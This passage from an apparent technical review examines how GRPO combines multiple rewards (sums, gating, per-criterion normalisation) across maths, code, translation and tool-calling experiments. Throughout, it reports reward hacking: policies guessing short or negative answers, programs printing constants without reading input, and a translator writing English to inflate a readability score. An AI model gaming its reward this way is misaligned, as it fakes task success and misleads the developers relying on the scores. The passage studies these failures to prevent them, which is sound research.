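The minimum fails for a different reason. It lies outside Theorem 1 because it gives no reward for meeting the secondary criterion alone. But it also gives no reward for a correct solution of 250 tokens, so the policy has no incentive to keep such solutions while it learns to write shorter ones. The policy learned to guess, and on Qwen3-4B 20.5% of its responses were both short and correct. Gating reached 33.2%, even though the minimum directly rewards this combination. When the secondary criterion is a negative answer, the minimum gives a reward only on the few problems whose answer is negative. The smaller model learned less from this reward than from correctness alone but didn't collapse, while the larger one gave negative answers 76% of the time.

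The Lagrangian runs give the clearest evidence that a collapse can persist after its cause is removed. Once short answers became common, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. Neither model recovered. One likely reason is that a policy that always guesses produces very similar responses, which leave GRPO little to reinforce. On Qwen3-4B, sampling four answers instead of one raised the share of solved problems only from 20.6% to 22.2%.

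A penalty for drifting from the original model didn't help either. With the sum and a weak penalty, both models collapsed in both settings. With a penalty 100 times as strong, they barely learned anything.

### Fast programs and larger models

Li and colleagues obtained similar results with programming problems. The primary criterion was that a program passes all its tests. The secondary criterion was a running time below 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs achieve, or below 3 milliseconds, which no correct program achieved on the 185 held-out problems. These are the pass@4 scores:

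| Reward | Under 60 ms, 1.7B | Under 60 ms, 4B | Under 3 ms, 1.7B | Under 3 ms, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.176 | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.325 | 0.593 |
| Sum | 0.096 | 0.350 | 0.000 | 0.108 |
| Per-criterion normalisation | 0.148 | 0.372 | 0.016 | 0.123 |
| Gating | 0.355 | 0.595 | 0.335 | 0.585 |

In the examples Li and colleagues print, the model trained on the sum writes a program that outputs a constant without reading the input. For the same problem, the gated model replaces a slow loop over pairs with a single pass. Still, when the larger model was trained on the sum with the 60-millisecond limit, 20.1% of its programs were correct and faster than a human reference solution, against 16.4% after training on correctness alone and 21.5% with gating. A developer who had no use for slow correct programs would prefer the sum to correctness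 alone.

The collapse also appeared in larger models, but less uniformly. When the secondary reward was for negative answers, training on correctness alone gave a pass@4 of 0.939 on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.926 on Llama-3.1-8B. Summing the rewards reduced these scores to 0.081 and 0.075, while gating scored 0.935 and 0.936. With the brevity reward, which set a limit of 128 tokens for these models, correctness alone gave 76.6% accuracy on both models, and gating gave 65.7% and 62.7%. The Lagrangian constraint kept accuracy above 60% on both, and the sum kept it between 55% and 62% on the 8B model, which learned to reason within the limit. Gating had little or no advantage there over rules that failed badly on Qwen3.

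Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model in the study, reached 70.8% accuracy after training on correctness alone. When a reward for responses under 512 tokens was added to the correctness reward, accuracy fluctuated during training and ended at 57.9%, compared with 66.3% with gating. When the reward for negative answers was added instead, accuracy stayed within 2% of the correctness-only run for most of training and then fell to 4.4%, so a developer who had stopped early would have concluded that the combined reward was safe.

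### Why a small weight can fail

Li and colleagues found that giving the secondary criterion a smaller weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on Qwen3-1.7B with negative answers, and every run ended with an accuracy of 2% to 3%, compared with 31% for correctness alone.

The reason lies in how GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Take a group of eight responses in which two are short and none is correct, and let w be the weight of brevity. Two responses earn w and six earn 0. The mean is 0.25w and the standard deviation is 0.433w, so the advantage of each short response is

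(w − 0.25w) / 0.433w = 1.73

and that of each long response is −0.58. The weight cancels. A weight of 0.001 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1, unless it is so small that the tiny constant that implementations add to the standard deviation starts to matter. If only one of the eight is short, its advantage is 2.65.

Giving brevity a small weight works when the group contains a correct response. Suppose that one of the six long responses is correct, and that the weights are 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity. The correct response then has an advantage of +2.62, and the short ones have −0.13. The weights therefore protect correctness only on problems that the policy already solves occasionally. Before training, 6.8% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were correct. If all problems were equally hard, about 57% of groups of eight would contain no correct response.

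*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same cancellation for a method that trains without reference answers and uses agreement with the majority as a stand-in for correctness. When all the responses in a group agree, the main reward is constant and the secondary reward determines the advantages, no matter how small its coefficient is. This is harmless if the responses are all correct, since the developer wants the shorter of two correct answers, but the whole group may agree on a wrong answer.

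Li and colleagues also computed the largest safe ratio of the secondary weight to the primary weight in their simplified problem, with incompatible criteria and groups of eight:

| Success rate ρ | Without dividing by the standard deviation | GRPO, policy starts mostly with the hard action | GRPO, policy starts mostly with the easy action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
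| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

The zero means the easy action won at every ratio tested, down to 0.001. With GRPO, the secondary weight can be larger than with the simpler update when success is common, but it must be much smaller when success is rare. A training set usually contains some problems that the policy almost never solves, and no single weight is safe for those.

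Leaving out the division restores the effect of the weights, but it can also make training fail. When Liu and colleagues left it out in their tool-calling task, Qwen2.5-1.5B never learned the required format, whereas 76% of its responses followed the format after ordinary GRPO. Li and colleagues tested this variant only with equal weights, and training collapsed on both Qwen3 models in all four settings. These experiments did not test whether the variant would be safe with a small secondary weight.

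The weighted sum held up in one column of the mathematics results, Qwen3-4B with negative answers, where its pass@4 of 0.616 was close to the 0.634 reached with correctness alone. This may be because the larger model soon solved enough problems for most groups to contain a correct response. The run may also have ended too soon to show a collapse, as the late collapse of the 30B model suggests.

### Paying for brevity only in correct answers

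Gating removes the cancellation by changing which responses can earn anything. With P for the score on the primary criterion and S for the score on the secondary one, the reward is

R = P(1 + λS) / (1 + λ)

where λ (lambda) is a positive number that sets the value of the secondary criterion. Li and colleagues used λ = 1, which gives 0 for any wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct long answer and 1 for a correct short one. In the group with two short responses and none correct, every reward is 0 and the policy doesn't change. For several secondary criteria, the formula adds a term λS for each in the numerator and a λ for each in the denominator.

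Theorem 2 shows that gating the reward reverses the earlier result. If ρ is above 0 and η is below 1, GRPO with the gated reward drives the probability of the hard action towards 1, from any starting point and for any positive λ. A response that meets only the secondary criterion receives the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. With the same random draws, the hard action now receives at least as much reward as the easy one, and sometimes more. In the example where GRPO with the summed reward took 10,235 updates to reach the easy action, GRPO with the gated reward reaches the hard action in 395.

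Gating did not make brevity free in the experiments. It shortened responses by 33% on Qwen3-1.7B and 44% on Qwen3-4B compared with correctness alone, while pass@4 fell by 3 and 5 points. The outcomes for the smaller model show where the brevity came from:

| Reward | Correct and short | Correct and long | Wrong and short | Wrong and long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 4% | 27% | 7% | 62% |
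| Sum | 12% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Gating | 16% | 12% | 39% | 33% |

The gated policy gave short wrong answers more than five times as often as the policy trained on correctness alone, although it was never rewarded for them. It seems to have learned to answer briefly on some problems and carried this over to problems where it didn't work. It would have got most of those problems wrong anyway, so accuracy fell by only 3 points, from 31% to 28%. Results changed little with λ, and accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% for values from 0.25 to 4.

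Gating can also penalise correct work. Suppose a group has six correct short responses, one correct long response and one wrong response. With λ = 1, the correct long response has an advantage of −0.90, so the update makes it less likely. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that a correct response can also be penalised when the reward is a weighted sum of correctness and other rewards. On easy problems, the developer wants long responses to become less likely. But the policy may also stop producing long solutions where it needs them, and *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that combining length penalties with correctness rewards often lowers accuracy. It attributes part of the loss to a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the problem, even when the reward subtracts the penalty only from correct answers.

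Other researchers have built more gradual versions. An earlier reward by Arora and Zanette, whose formula appears in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), compares the length of a correct response with the lengths of other correct responses to the same prompt. A long solution therefore loses little if the problem always needs one. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) similarly give the highest length reward to the shortest correct response and a small minimum to the longest. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 4.6% in accuracy on Olympiad problems, and its responses were 46.3% shorter. These results can't be attributed to gating alone, because the method also cuts reasoning off early during training to expose the policy to shorter solutions.

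*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends a gradual gate for a model that searches for information. The main reward is F1, a score between 0 and 1 for how well the answer matches the reference. The gate multiplies the secondary scores, such as grounding and search cost, by F1 × sigmoid(F1). The sigmoid only varies between 0.5 and 0.73 over this range, so the gating effect comes almost entirely from the F1 factor. A half-right answer (F1 = 0.5) still collects about 31% of the secondary rewards. That suits tasks with partial credit, but it also lets the model gain reward by improving the secondary scores of answers that are only half right.

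Li and colleagues also compared gating with rubric dropout, which leaves randomly chosen criteria out of the reward during training. With two criteria, they left the secondary score out for half of the groups. Rubric dropout failed in three of the four mathematics settings and succeeded only on Qwen3-4B with negative answers, where the weighted sum had also succeeded. They then rewarded correctness, brevity and negative answers together. With both the plain sum and rubric dropout, accuracy fell to 1.6% on the smaller model and 1.8% on the larger one. The policies first learned to be brief and then to give negative answers. Gating kept accuracy at 25.5% and 45.2%, compared with 31.0% and 50.3% when only correctness was rewarded.

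A likely reason is that a group with no correct response provides no learning signal when its secondary scores are dropped, so on hard problems all the learning still comes from groups that keep those scores. Two or three criteria are also a hard test for a method meant for rubrics, where many items remain after one is dropped.

### A looser length limit

A limit of 200 tokens is strict for mathematics, since the correctness-only policies averaged more than 300. Liu and colleagues used a more realistic limit of 4,000 tokens. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on 40,000 competition problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within the limit. They tried four weights for the length reward, first giving it to every response within the limit and then only to correct ones. The second version is equivalent to gating with λ equal to the weight, apart from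 a constant scale that GRPO cancels.

The table gives their results with GRPO, in percent. The averages cover five mathematics tests. AIME is the hardest of these for this model apart from Minerva, on which the untrained model scored 49.8%.

| Who receives the length reward | Weight | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit | Average accuracy | Average over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
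| Untrained model | – | 55.4 | 85.6 | 68.0 | 54.2 |
| All responses | 1 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 68.3 | 0.9 |
| All responses | 0.75 | 51.2 | 2.5 | 67.8 | 1.0 |
| All responses | 0.5 | 52.1 | 2.3 | 68.7 | 0.9 |
| All responses | 0.25 | 53.3 | 4.9 | 68.8 | 2.1 |
| Correct responses only | 1 | 53.3 | 29.2 | 68.3 | 10.7 |
| Correct responses only | 0.75 | 55.5 | 38.3 | 70.0 | 14.6 |
| Correct responses only | 0.5 | 56.5 | 43.8 | 70.4 | 17.1 |
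| Correct responses only | 0.25 | 56.8 | 51.2 | 70.6 | 20.2 |

Even with equal weights, average accuracy stayed level while nearly all responses came within the limit. The model produced nothing like the nine-token guesses. Accuracy fell mainly on AIME, by 5 points. In the terms of the simplified problem, the two criteria are highly compatible on most problems because the model can solve them within 4,000 tokens, but AIME problems often need more.

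In the training curves for the smaller DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the score for length, the easy criterion, reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered, whereas the Qwen3 policies of Li and colleagues did not recover after their collapse. With GRPO, correctness began to decline again after about 400 steps.

Liu and colleagues conclude that lowering the length reward's weight doesn't reliably make the policy prioritize correctness, but that conditioning the reward on correctness does. Their results support a weaker claim. On AIME, a weight of 0.25 without conditioning matched the 53.3% accuracy of conditioning at full weight, with far fewer responses over the length limit. On average, it was better on both measures. Conditioning had an advantage only when combined with a lower weight, which raised average accuracy above 70%, higher than any weight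 achieved without conditioning. However, 15% to 20% of responses then exceeded the limit. The conditioned reward doesn't penalize wrong answers for being long, so the policy has little incentive to keep them short.

The choice of normalisation mattered as much. When Liu and colleagues normalised each criterion separately, the conditioned reward at full weight gave an average accuracy of 70.4% with only 4.9% of responses over the limit.

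Another of their experiments supports the earlier point about failed attempts. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on programming problems with a reward for passing tests and a conditioned length reward, then added an unconditional reward for code that runs without errors. A program that prints a constant would earn the new reward too. But with GRPO the pass rate rose on three of four test sets and fell by less than a point on the fourth, and the share of faulty programs on one set dropped from 14.1% to 3.9%. A program that seriously attempts the problem but gives wrong output usually still runs, so it keeps the easy reward and the policy gains nothing by giving up. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, by contrast, a working program could not finish in 3 milliseconds, so the policy had to abandon the task to earn the point.

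### What gating depends on

Li and colleagues invented their secondary rewards to control how compatible the criteria were. No developer would set out to reward negative answers, and a brevity limit below the usual length of a correct solution encourages guessing. Their experiments show that a policy can stop answering correctly even while correct answers are still rewarded. But they are a poor guide to how much an ordinary format or length reward would reduce accuracy, and the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that the reduction can be small.

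The theorems cover two criteria with scores of 0 or 1, and Li and colleagues leave problems with several primary criteria to future work. Medical rubrics have several primary criteria. In the bicarbonate rubric, the formula and the safe first dose each have a weight of 5. If the formula were the gate, a response that applied it correctly but recommended the dangerous full dose could still earn credit for showing its calculation. If the safe dose were the gate, a response that recommended it could earn credit for sound explanations built on a wrong formula. Requiring both would have the same problem as using the minimum, because a response that got only one right would earn no more than a response that got neither.

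The gate makes the policy put the primary score first but doesn't make that score a better measure of correctness, so it also needs a reliable grader. In mathematics and programming, a program compares the answer with a known one or runs the tests, and it seldom accepts a wrong answer. When a language model judges correctness, a response that it wrongly marks correct passes the gate and collects every secondary reward as well. Li and colleagues train briefly on each criterion and choose as primary the one that changes the policy least, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward.

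## Translation scored on accuracy and readability

The programs that graded mathematics and code mostly returned 0 or 1, which keeps the criteria on similar scales, but learned graders have no common scale. One may give nearly every response a score between 0.6 and 0.7, while another uses its whole range. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues studied how this affects GRPO in *MO-GRPO*. They trained three open-weight models with about 3 billion parameters (Llama-3.2, Qwen2.5 and the Japanese model Sarashina) to translate English into easily readable Japanese, but the Llama model ended up writing English.

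The policy wrote eight translations of each text, and the reward was the sum of two scores. BLEURT, a learned metric, scored accuracy by comparing each translation with a reference translation. jReadability, a formula, scored readability. One source text says that technology has changed life over the past decade and that many people work from home. The Llama model trained on the sum wrote an English paraphrase that leaves out working from home. It scored 0.99 on readability and 0.57 on accuracy, for a total of 1.56. A Llama model trained with a modified method wrote a Japanese translation that scored 0.40 on readability and 0.69 on accuracy, for a total of 1.09. The Japanese translation is still clumsy and says that people work from "homework".

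The high readability score follows from the way the formula works. In the version that Hasebe and Lee (2015) presented, the score is

11.724 − 0.056L − 0.126C − 0.042N − 0.145V − 0.044F

where L is the average number of words per sentence. The other letters are percentages of all words: C for words of Chinese origin, N for native Japanese words, V for verbs and F for one class of function words. Higher scores mean easier text, and the easiest level ends at about 6.4. If the software finds no Japanese words at all, only the deduction for sentence length remains, and the 14-word English paraphrase would score 10.9. Ichihara and colleagues report scores between 0 and 1, so they must have rescaled the formula, but English would avoid the same deductions. The formula was never meant for such text: according to the description of its Python version on PyPI, a software repository, it is for non-native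 speakers who are learning to read Japanese.

BLEURT scored the English paraphrase only 0.12 lower than the Japanese translation. The paraphrase's readability score was 0.59 higher, so the sum of its two scores was also higher.

### Why the wider spread wins

As the formula for two criteria showed, a criterion's pull on the GRPO advantage grows with the spread of its scores. Theorem 1 in *MO-GRPO* expresses this as a correlation between the score Rᵢ on criterion i and the advantage A:

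corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σᵢσ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of criterion i's scores, σ is the standard deviation of the sum, and Xᵢ is the total of the covariances between criterion i and the other criteria. The theorem assumes an infinitely large group, and in real groups the correlation fluctuates around the value it gives. If the criteria are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the correlation is σᵢ/σ.

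Ichihara and colleagues simulated two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. The standard deviation of their sum is √(1 + 25) = 5.10, so the advantage has a correlation of 0.20 with the first reward and 0.98 with the second. Four invented responses with the same standard deviations illustrate the effect, with scores given relative to the group's average.

| Response | First criterion | Second criterion | Sum | GRPO advantage | Sum after normalising each criterion |
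|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −5 | −4 | −0.78 | 0 |
| B | −1 | +5 | +4 | +0.78 | 0 |
| C | +1 | +5 | +6 | +1.18 | +2 |
| D | −1 | −5 | −6 | −1.18 | −2 |

A has the top score in the group on the first criterion and B has the top score on the second, but GRPO makes A less likely and B more likely. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards, one of which supplies 91% of the variance of the sum but hardly correlates with the other two.

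The spreads in the translation task were less extreme. For Llama, readability scores varied 2.4 to 3.4 times as much as accuracy scores, depending on the type of text. These figures come from translations of different sentences, whereas GRPO compares translations of the same sentence. However, the training curves for Sarashina also show a consistently larger spread for readability. Ichihara and colleagues found that the two scores were also negatively correlated, at least in training with their modified method. By Theorem 1, if readability varies three times as much as accuracy and their correlation is below −1/3, the advantage is negatively correlated with accuracy, so GRPO tends to reinforce the less accurate translations.

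### Normalising each criterion separately

The modified method, which is also called MO-GRPO, changes the order of two operations. GRPO adds the scores and then normalises the sum. Per-criterion normalisation works as follows:

1. For each criterion, compute the mean and standard deviation of its scores within the group.
2. Subtract the mean from each response's score and divide by the standard deviation.
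3. Add the normalised scores of each response to get its advantage.

Doubling all the scores from one grader now changes nothing. With K uncorrelated criteria, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two. With only two criteria, these correlations are always equal, even if the criteria are correlated with each other. With three or more, criteria that rise and fall together still correlate more strongly with the advantage. Theorem 2 in *MO-GRPO* gives correlations of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.45 when two criteria always agree and a third is independent of them.

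Ichihara and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare each trained model's translations with those the same model produced before training, considering both accuracy and readability. Because GPT-4o-mini was not used in training, the win rate from these comparisons is more informative than the two training scores.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Wins against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
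| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| Llama | Per-criterion normalisation | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.67 | 0.73 | 68.4% |
| Sarashina | Per-criterion normalisation | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
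| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.67 | 0.66 | 69.6% |
| Qwen | Per-criterion normalisation | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

With Llama, GRPO raised the sum of the two scores from 1.32 to 1.50 while the translations got worse, which is metric hacking. Sarashina lost almost as much accuracy under GRPO, yet the judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's in 66.0% of cases. A drop on one criterion therefore doesn't prove that the translations are worse. Readers who asked for easy Japanese may accept slightly less accurate wording. The loss of accuracy was avoidable, though, because per-criterion normalisation improved both scores and the judge preferred its translations more often. Its accuracy was also only slightly below the 0.70 that Sarashina reached when trained on BLEURT alone.

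The Qwen results are harder to explain because per-criterion normalisation left both training scores within 0.01 of where they started, yet the judge preferred the new translations in 88.8% of cases. The judge must have responded to something the two averages don't capture. Ichihara and colleagues did no human evaluation, so it isn't clear whether readers would see the same improvement.

The same pattern was weaker in larger models. With Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO raised readability from 0.66 to 0.69 without lowering accuracy. With Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.57 under GRPO and rose to 0.62 under per-criterion normalisation. Before training, Llama-3-8B already scored 0.59 for accuracy and 0.89 for readability, close to the smaller Llama's scores after hacking, so it may have been answering in English from the start.

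### Chinese, and a repaired grader

Ichihara and colleagues repeated the experiment with Chinese, using a learned readability model called TRank. Llama's TRank scores varied 11 to 24 times as much as its BLEURT scores on literary, social-media and speech texts. After GRPO, 68.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after training with per-criterion normalisation. The win rates were 33.2% for GRPO and 71.7% for per-criterion normalisation.

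Leaving out the division by the standard deviation helped all three models in Japanese but not Llama in Chinese, where the win rate was 28.3%. This variant gives the criteria the same relative influence as ordinary GRPO, so it can't correct a difference in their spread. It probably helped in Japanese because raw readability scores differ by only a few tenths. Without the division, the advantages are small, and the penalty for drifting from the original model limits how far the policy moves. TRank scores differ by a point or more, so the advantages stay large.

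The Chinese experiment also tested whether a fault in the grader caused the problem. Ichihara and colleagues added a heavy penalty to TRank for any output that a language detector did not recognise as Chinese. With this penalty, only 1.2% of outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, and GRPO won 71.5% of comparisons, close to the 74.0% for per-criterion normalisation. The repaired readability score still varied more than BLEURT and still had more influence on training. So a wide spread determines which criterion training favours, but the damage here occurred because that criterion gave high scores to text in the wrong language. Per-criterion normalisation reduced the reward the policy gained from this fault but did not correct the grader.

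Ichihara and colleagues also prevented hacking without normalising within each group, by estimating one mean and one standard deviation per criterion from older translation data and keeping them fixed throughout training. The results were slightly worse. Dividing by a fixed standard deviation is the same as choosing a fixed weight, so a well-chosen weight would have been enough for this task. But the right weight depends on the data. Llama's readability scores averaged 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media, and their spread also varied.

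A simpler experiment involves no language. The policy chooses among 50 options, and three rewards measure each option's quality with random noise. The standard deviations of the noise are 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second reward also subtracts a tenth of the first. In five runs with different random seeds, GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while per-criterion normalisation improved all three. The rewards don't really conflict, since all three favour the same options on average. GRPO did poorly because the noisiest reward had the most influence on its updates. If the policy picked options at random, quality differences would be about a third as large as the noise in the plain sum of the rewards, and more than twice as large as the noise after per-criterion normalisation.

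The example favours normalisation because the reward with the smallest spread is also the most precise. A small spread can equally mean that the responses barely differ. If eight translations have BLEURT scores within 0.01 of each other, normalisation scales these differences up to the size of a real gap in quality.

### Different profiles, identical advantages

Liu and colleagues recommend almost the same normalisation, but their concern is that GRPO gives identical advantages to groups that differ in important ways, even when all criteria have the same scale. They add a fourth step, which subtracts the mean of all advantages in the training batch and divides by their standard deviation. This stops the updates from growing with the number of criteria, and without it some of their runs failed to converge.

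They illustrate this with two responses and two criteria scored 0 or 1. The advantages in the table and in the three-response example after it use the sample standard deviation, which divides by the number of responses minus one.

| First response | Second response | Totals | GRPO advantages | Advantages after normalising each criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets neither | Meets one | 0, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
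| Meets neither | Meets both | 0, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| Meets one | Meets both | 1, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Meets only the first | Meets only the second | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With GRPO, a response that beats the other response on both criteria gets no more reinforcement than one that beats it on a single criterion. Per-criterion normalisation doubles the advantage of the response that wins on both. But the last row stays the same, because neither method gives a correct response without the required format a higher advantage than a wrong response with it.

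Liu and colleagues suggest that a third response would break such ties. In their example, the first two responses meet only the first criterion and the third meets only the second. However, the normalised scores are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) on the first criterion and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) on the second, which still add up to zero for each response. The normalised scores cancel out whenever the raw scores on two equally weighted criteria add up to the same total for every response, because each response's normalised score on one criterion is then the negative of its score on the other.

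Per-criterion normalisation does break ties in more varied groups. Suppose one of eight responses is correct but long, two are short but wrong, and five are neither correct nor short. With a standard deviation that divides by the full number of responses, GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, +1.29. Per-criterion normalisation gives the correct response +2.07 and each short one +1.35, because it rewards rarer successes more. Because there are two short responses, brevity still gets more reinforcement in total, 2.71 against 2.07.

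Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) argue in *BalCapRL* that the profile aliasing described earlier also occurs with continuous scores. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to describe images, with rewards for correct statements, coverage and good language. The score on a test of correctness and coverage rose from 43.3 to 52.0 with per-criterion normalisation but fell to 38.0 with plain GRPO, which also made captions about a quarter shorter than before training. They attribute the fall to aliasing, but a difference in spread between the three rewards could have had the same effect. When they removed the limits on caption length, the score fell to 39.0 even with normalisation.

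### Calling tools in the right format

In their tool-calling experiment, Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples, with four responses per question. The correctness reward compares tool names, parameter names and parameter values with a reference, and the format reward checks that all required fields appear in the right order. Results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark, are averages over five runs.

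| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Per-criterion normalisation | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Per-criterion normalisation | 40.9% | 82.2% |

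Per-criterion normalisation did better on both criteria for both models, though accuracy was less than 3 points higher. GRPO also improved both criteria, so this was not metric hacking. Unlike in the translation task, the more important criterion had the wider range. *SAW* (2026) observed that in this task, with GRPO and equal weights, correctness levelled off early while format was still changing.

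The range probably also explains the 0% in the table. Without the division, a difference in format can add at most 1 to the gap between two responses, while correctness can add up to 6. When all four responses are equally correct, ordinary GRPO compensates by stretching the format difference to full size. The variant without the division fails even though it produces a slightly larger number of distinct advantages than ordinary GRPO, which suggests that this number is a poor guide to how well a method trains.

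Normalising each criterion breaks ties, but it also gives format much more influence relative to correctness. The experiment can't show which effect explains the gain. A run with rescaled rewards and ordinary GRPO would have separated the two effects.

Other comparisons support per-criterion normalisation mainly where the rewards' scales differ. In *Two is better than one*, one reward had a much larger spread. A model trained with per-criterion normalisation reached 73.0% on a school mathematics test and stayed near that level, while a model trained on the raw sum peaked early and then declined. Hu and colleagues compared the two methods on programming, with seven weighted rewards. Average pass rates differed by less than 0.2 points for three of four model sizes, and per-criterion normalisation was 1.6 points better for the largest. Four of those rewards form a chain, from valid syntax to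 passing all tests, and the reward for speed counts only if the program is correct. A policy therefore gains little by giving up on the tests, so normalisation has less to correct.

### Difficulty and importance

Per-criterion normalisation removes differences in scale, but one criterion can still be harder to meet than another. If no response in a group is correct, training on that group still reinforces only format and length, which is why Li and colleagues saw normalised training collapse when one criterion was much easier.

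One correct response may not prevent this. In the earlier example, response A is correct but untidy, while B and C are wrong but tidy. Under per-criterion normalisation, A gains 1.73 for being correct and loses 1 each for format and length, which gives it an advantage of −0.27. B and C get +1.42 each.

The early drop in correctness in Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments is a milder form of the problem, and it occurred with both methods. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME fell from 63.7% to 54.6% with GRPO and to 56.9% with per-criterion normalisation, which avoided about a quarter of the loss. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's accuracy fell from 29.8% to 23.1% with GRPO, but only to 29.4% with per-criterion normalisation.

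Giving every criterion equal influence is also a judgement about what matters. With five uncorrelated criteria, correctness accounts for only a fifth of the advantage's variance, whether the other four concern safety or punctuation. *What Broke & Why* reports four failed attempts to train a search model with variants of this method, and attributes two of the failures to a diluted correctness signal. These are brief notes on a single project, and one of the other runs ran out of memory, so they are weak evidence against the method.

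Ichihara and colleagues found a related problem when training models to follow instructions. One reward came from a model that tends to score long answers higher, and the other was higher for answers close in length to a reference. With per-criterion normalisation, Qwen's score from the reward model went from 5.55 to 5.51 and its length score from 0.42 to 0.44. GRPO raised the reward model score to 5.81 but lowered the length score to 0.36. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying close to the original model as the best outcome when both criteria matter, but a developer who cared more about answer quality would have gained almost nothing from training with per-criterion normalisation.

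They acknowledge that equal weights are unsuitable when criteria differ in priority or graders differ in reliability, and they propose unequal weights instead. Developers have to apply these weights after normalisation, as Liu and colleagues do, because step 2 cancels any weight applied to the raw scores. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a similar cancellation in agent training, where a deliberately small reward still produced normalised advantages of 5 to 9. Weights applied after normalisation may still have little effect if one criterion is much easier than the others. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 after normalisation, DeepSeek-R1-7B's average accuracy rose only from 68.8% to 69.3%.

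## Stricter rules for combining scores

Normalised and reweighted scores are still added together, so a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Other rules limit or prevent this. Three invented responses, scored from 0 to 1 on accuracy, clarity and brevity, show how these rules differ. X is accurate but unclear and long, Y is clear and short but mostly wrong, and Z is passable on all three. The minimum is a response's lowest score, and the product is its three scores multiplied. The gate returns the sum if accuracy is at least 0.5 and otherwise returns only the accuracy score.

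| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Sum | Minimum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.081 | 1.5 |
| Y | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.216 | 1.8 |

The sum ranks Y first and the other three rules rank Z first. But GRPO reinforces every response that scores above the group's average, so the ranking isn't all that matters. If X, Y and Z form a group, their advantages are:

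| Response | Sum | Minimum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1.16 | −0.39 | −1.41 | +0.48 |
| Y | +1.28 | −0.98 | +0.57 | −1.39 |
| Z | −0.12 | +1.37 | +0.84 | +0.91 |

The product still reinforces Y, whose reward is almost as high as Z's. It also penalises X, the most accurate response, more than any other rule does. Only the gate reinforces X. Whether that is desirable depends on how much the developer minds an accurate answer that is hard to read.

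### Several reward models for one quality

Much of the early evidence on the minimum comes from a related problem, in which several reward models score the same quality. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained sets of five reward models, called ensembles, on the same preference data. The five differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. If one model overrates a bad response, the others may not. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to Rₖ:

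- The mean is (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k.
- The minimum is min(R₁, …, Rₖ).
- The uncertainty-penalised mean is the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

For example, four of five models might give a bad response 1 point while the fifth mistakenly gives it 6. The mean is 2 and the variance is 4. With λ = 0.5, the penalised mean is 0, and the minimum is 1. A better response that gets 1.5 from all five models scores 1.5 under every rule, so only the mean ranks the bad response higher.

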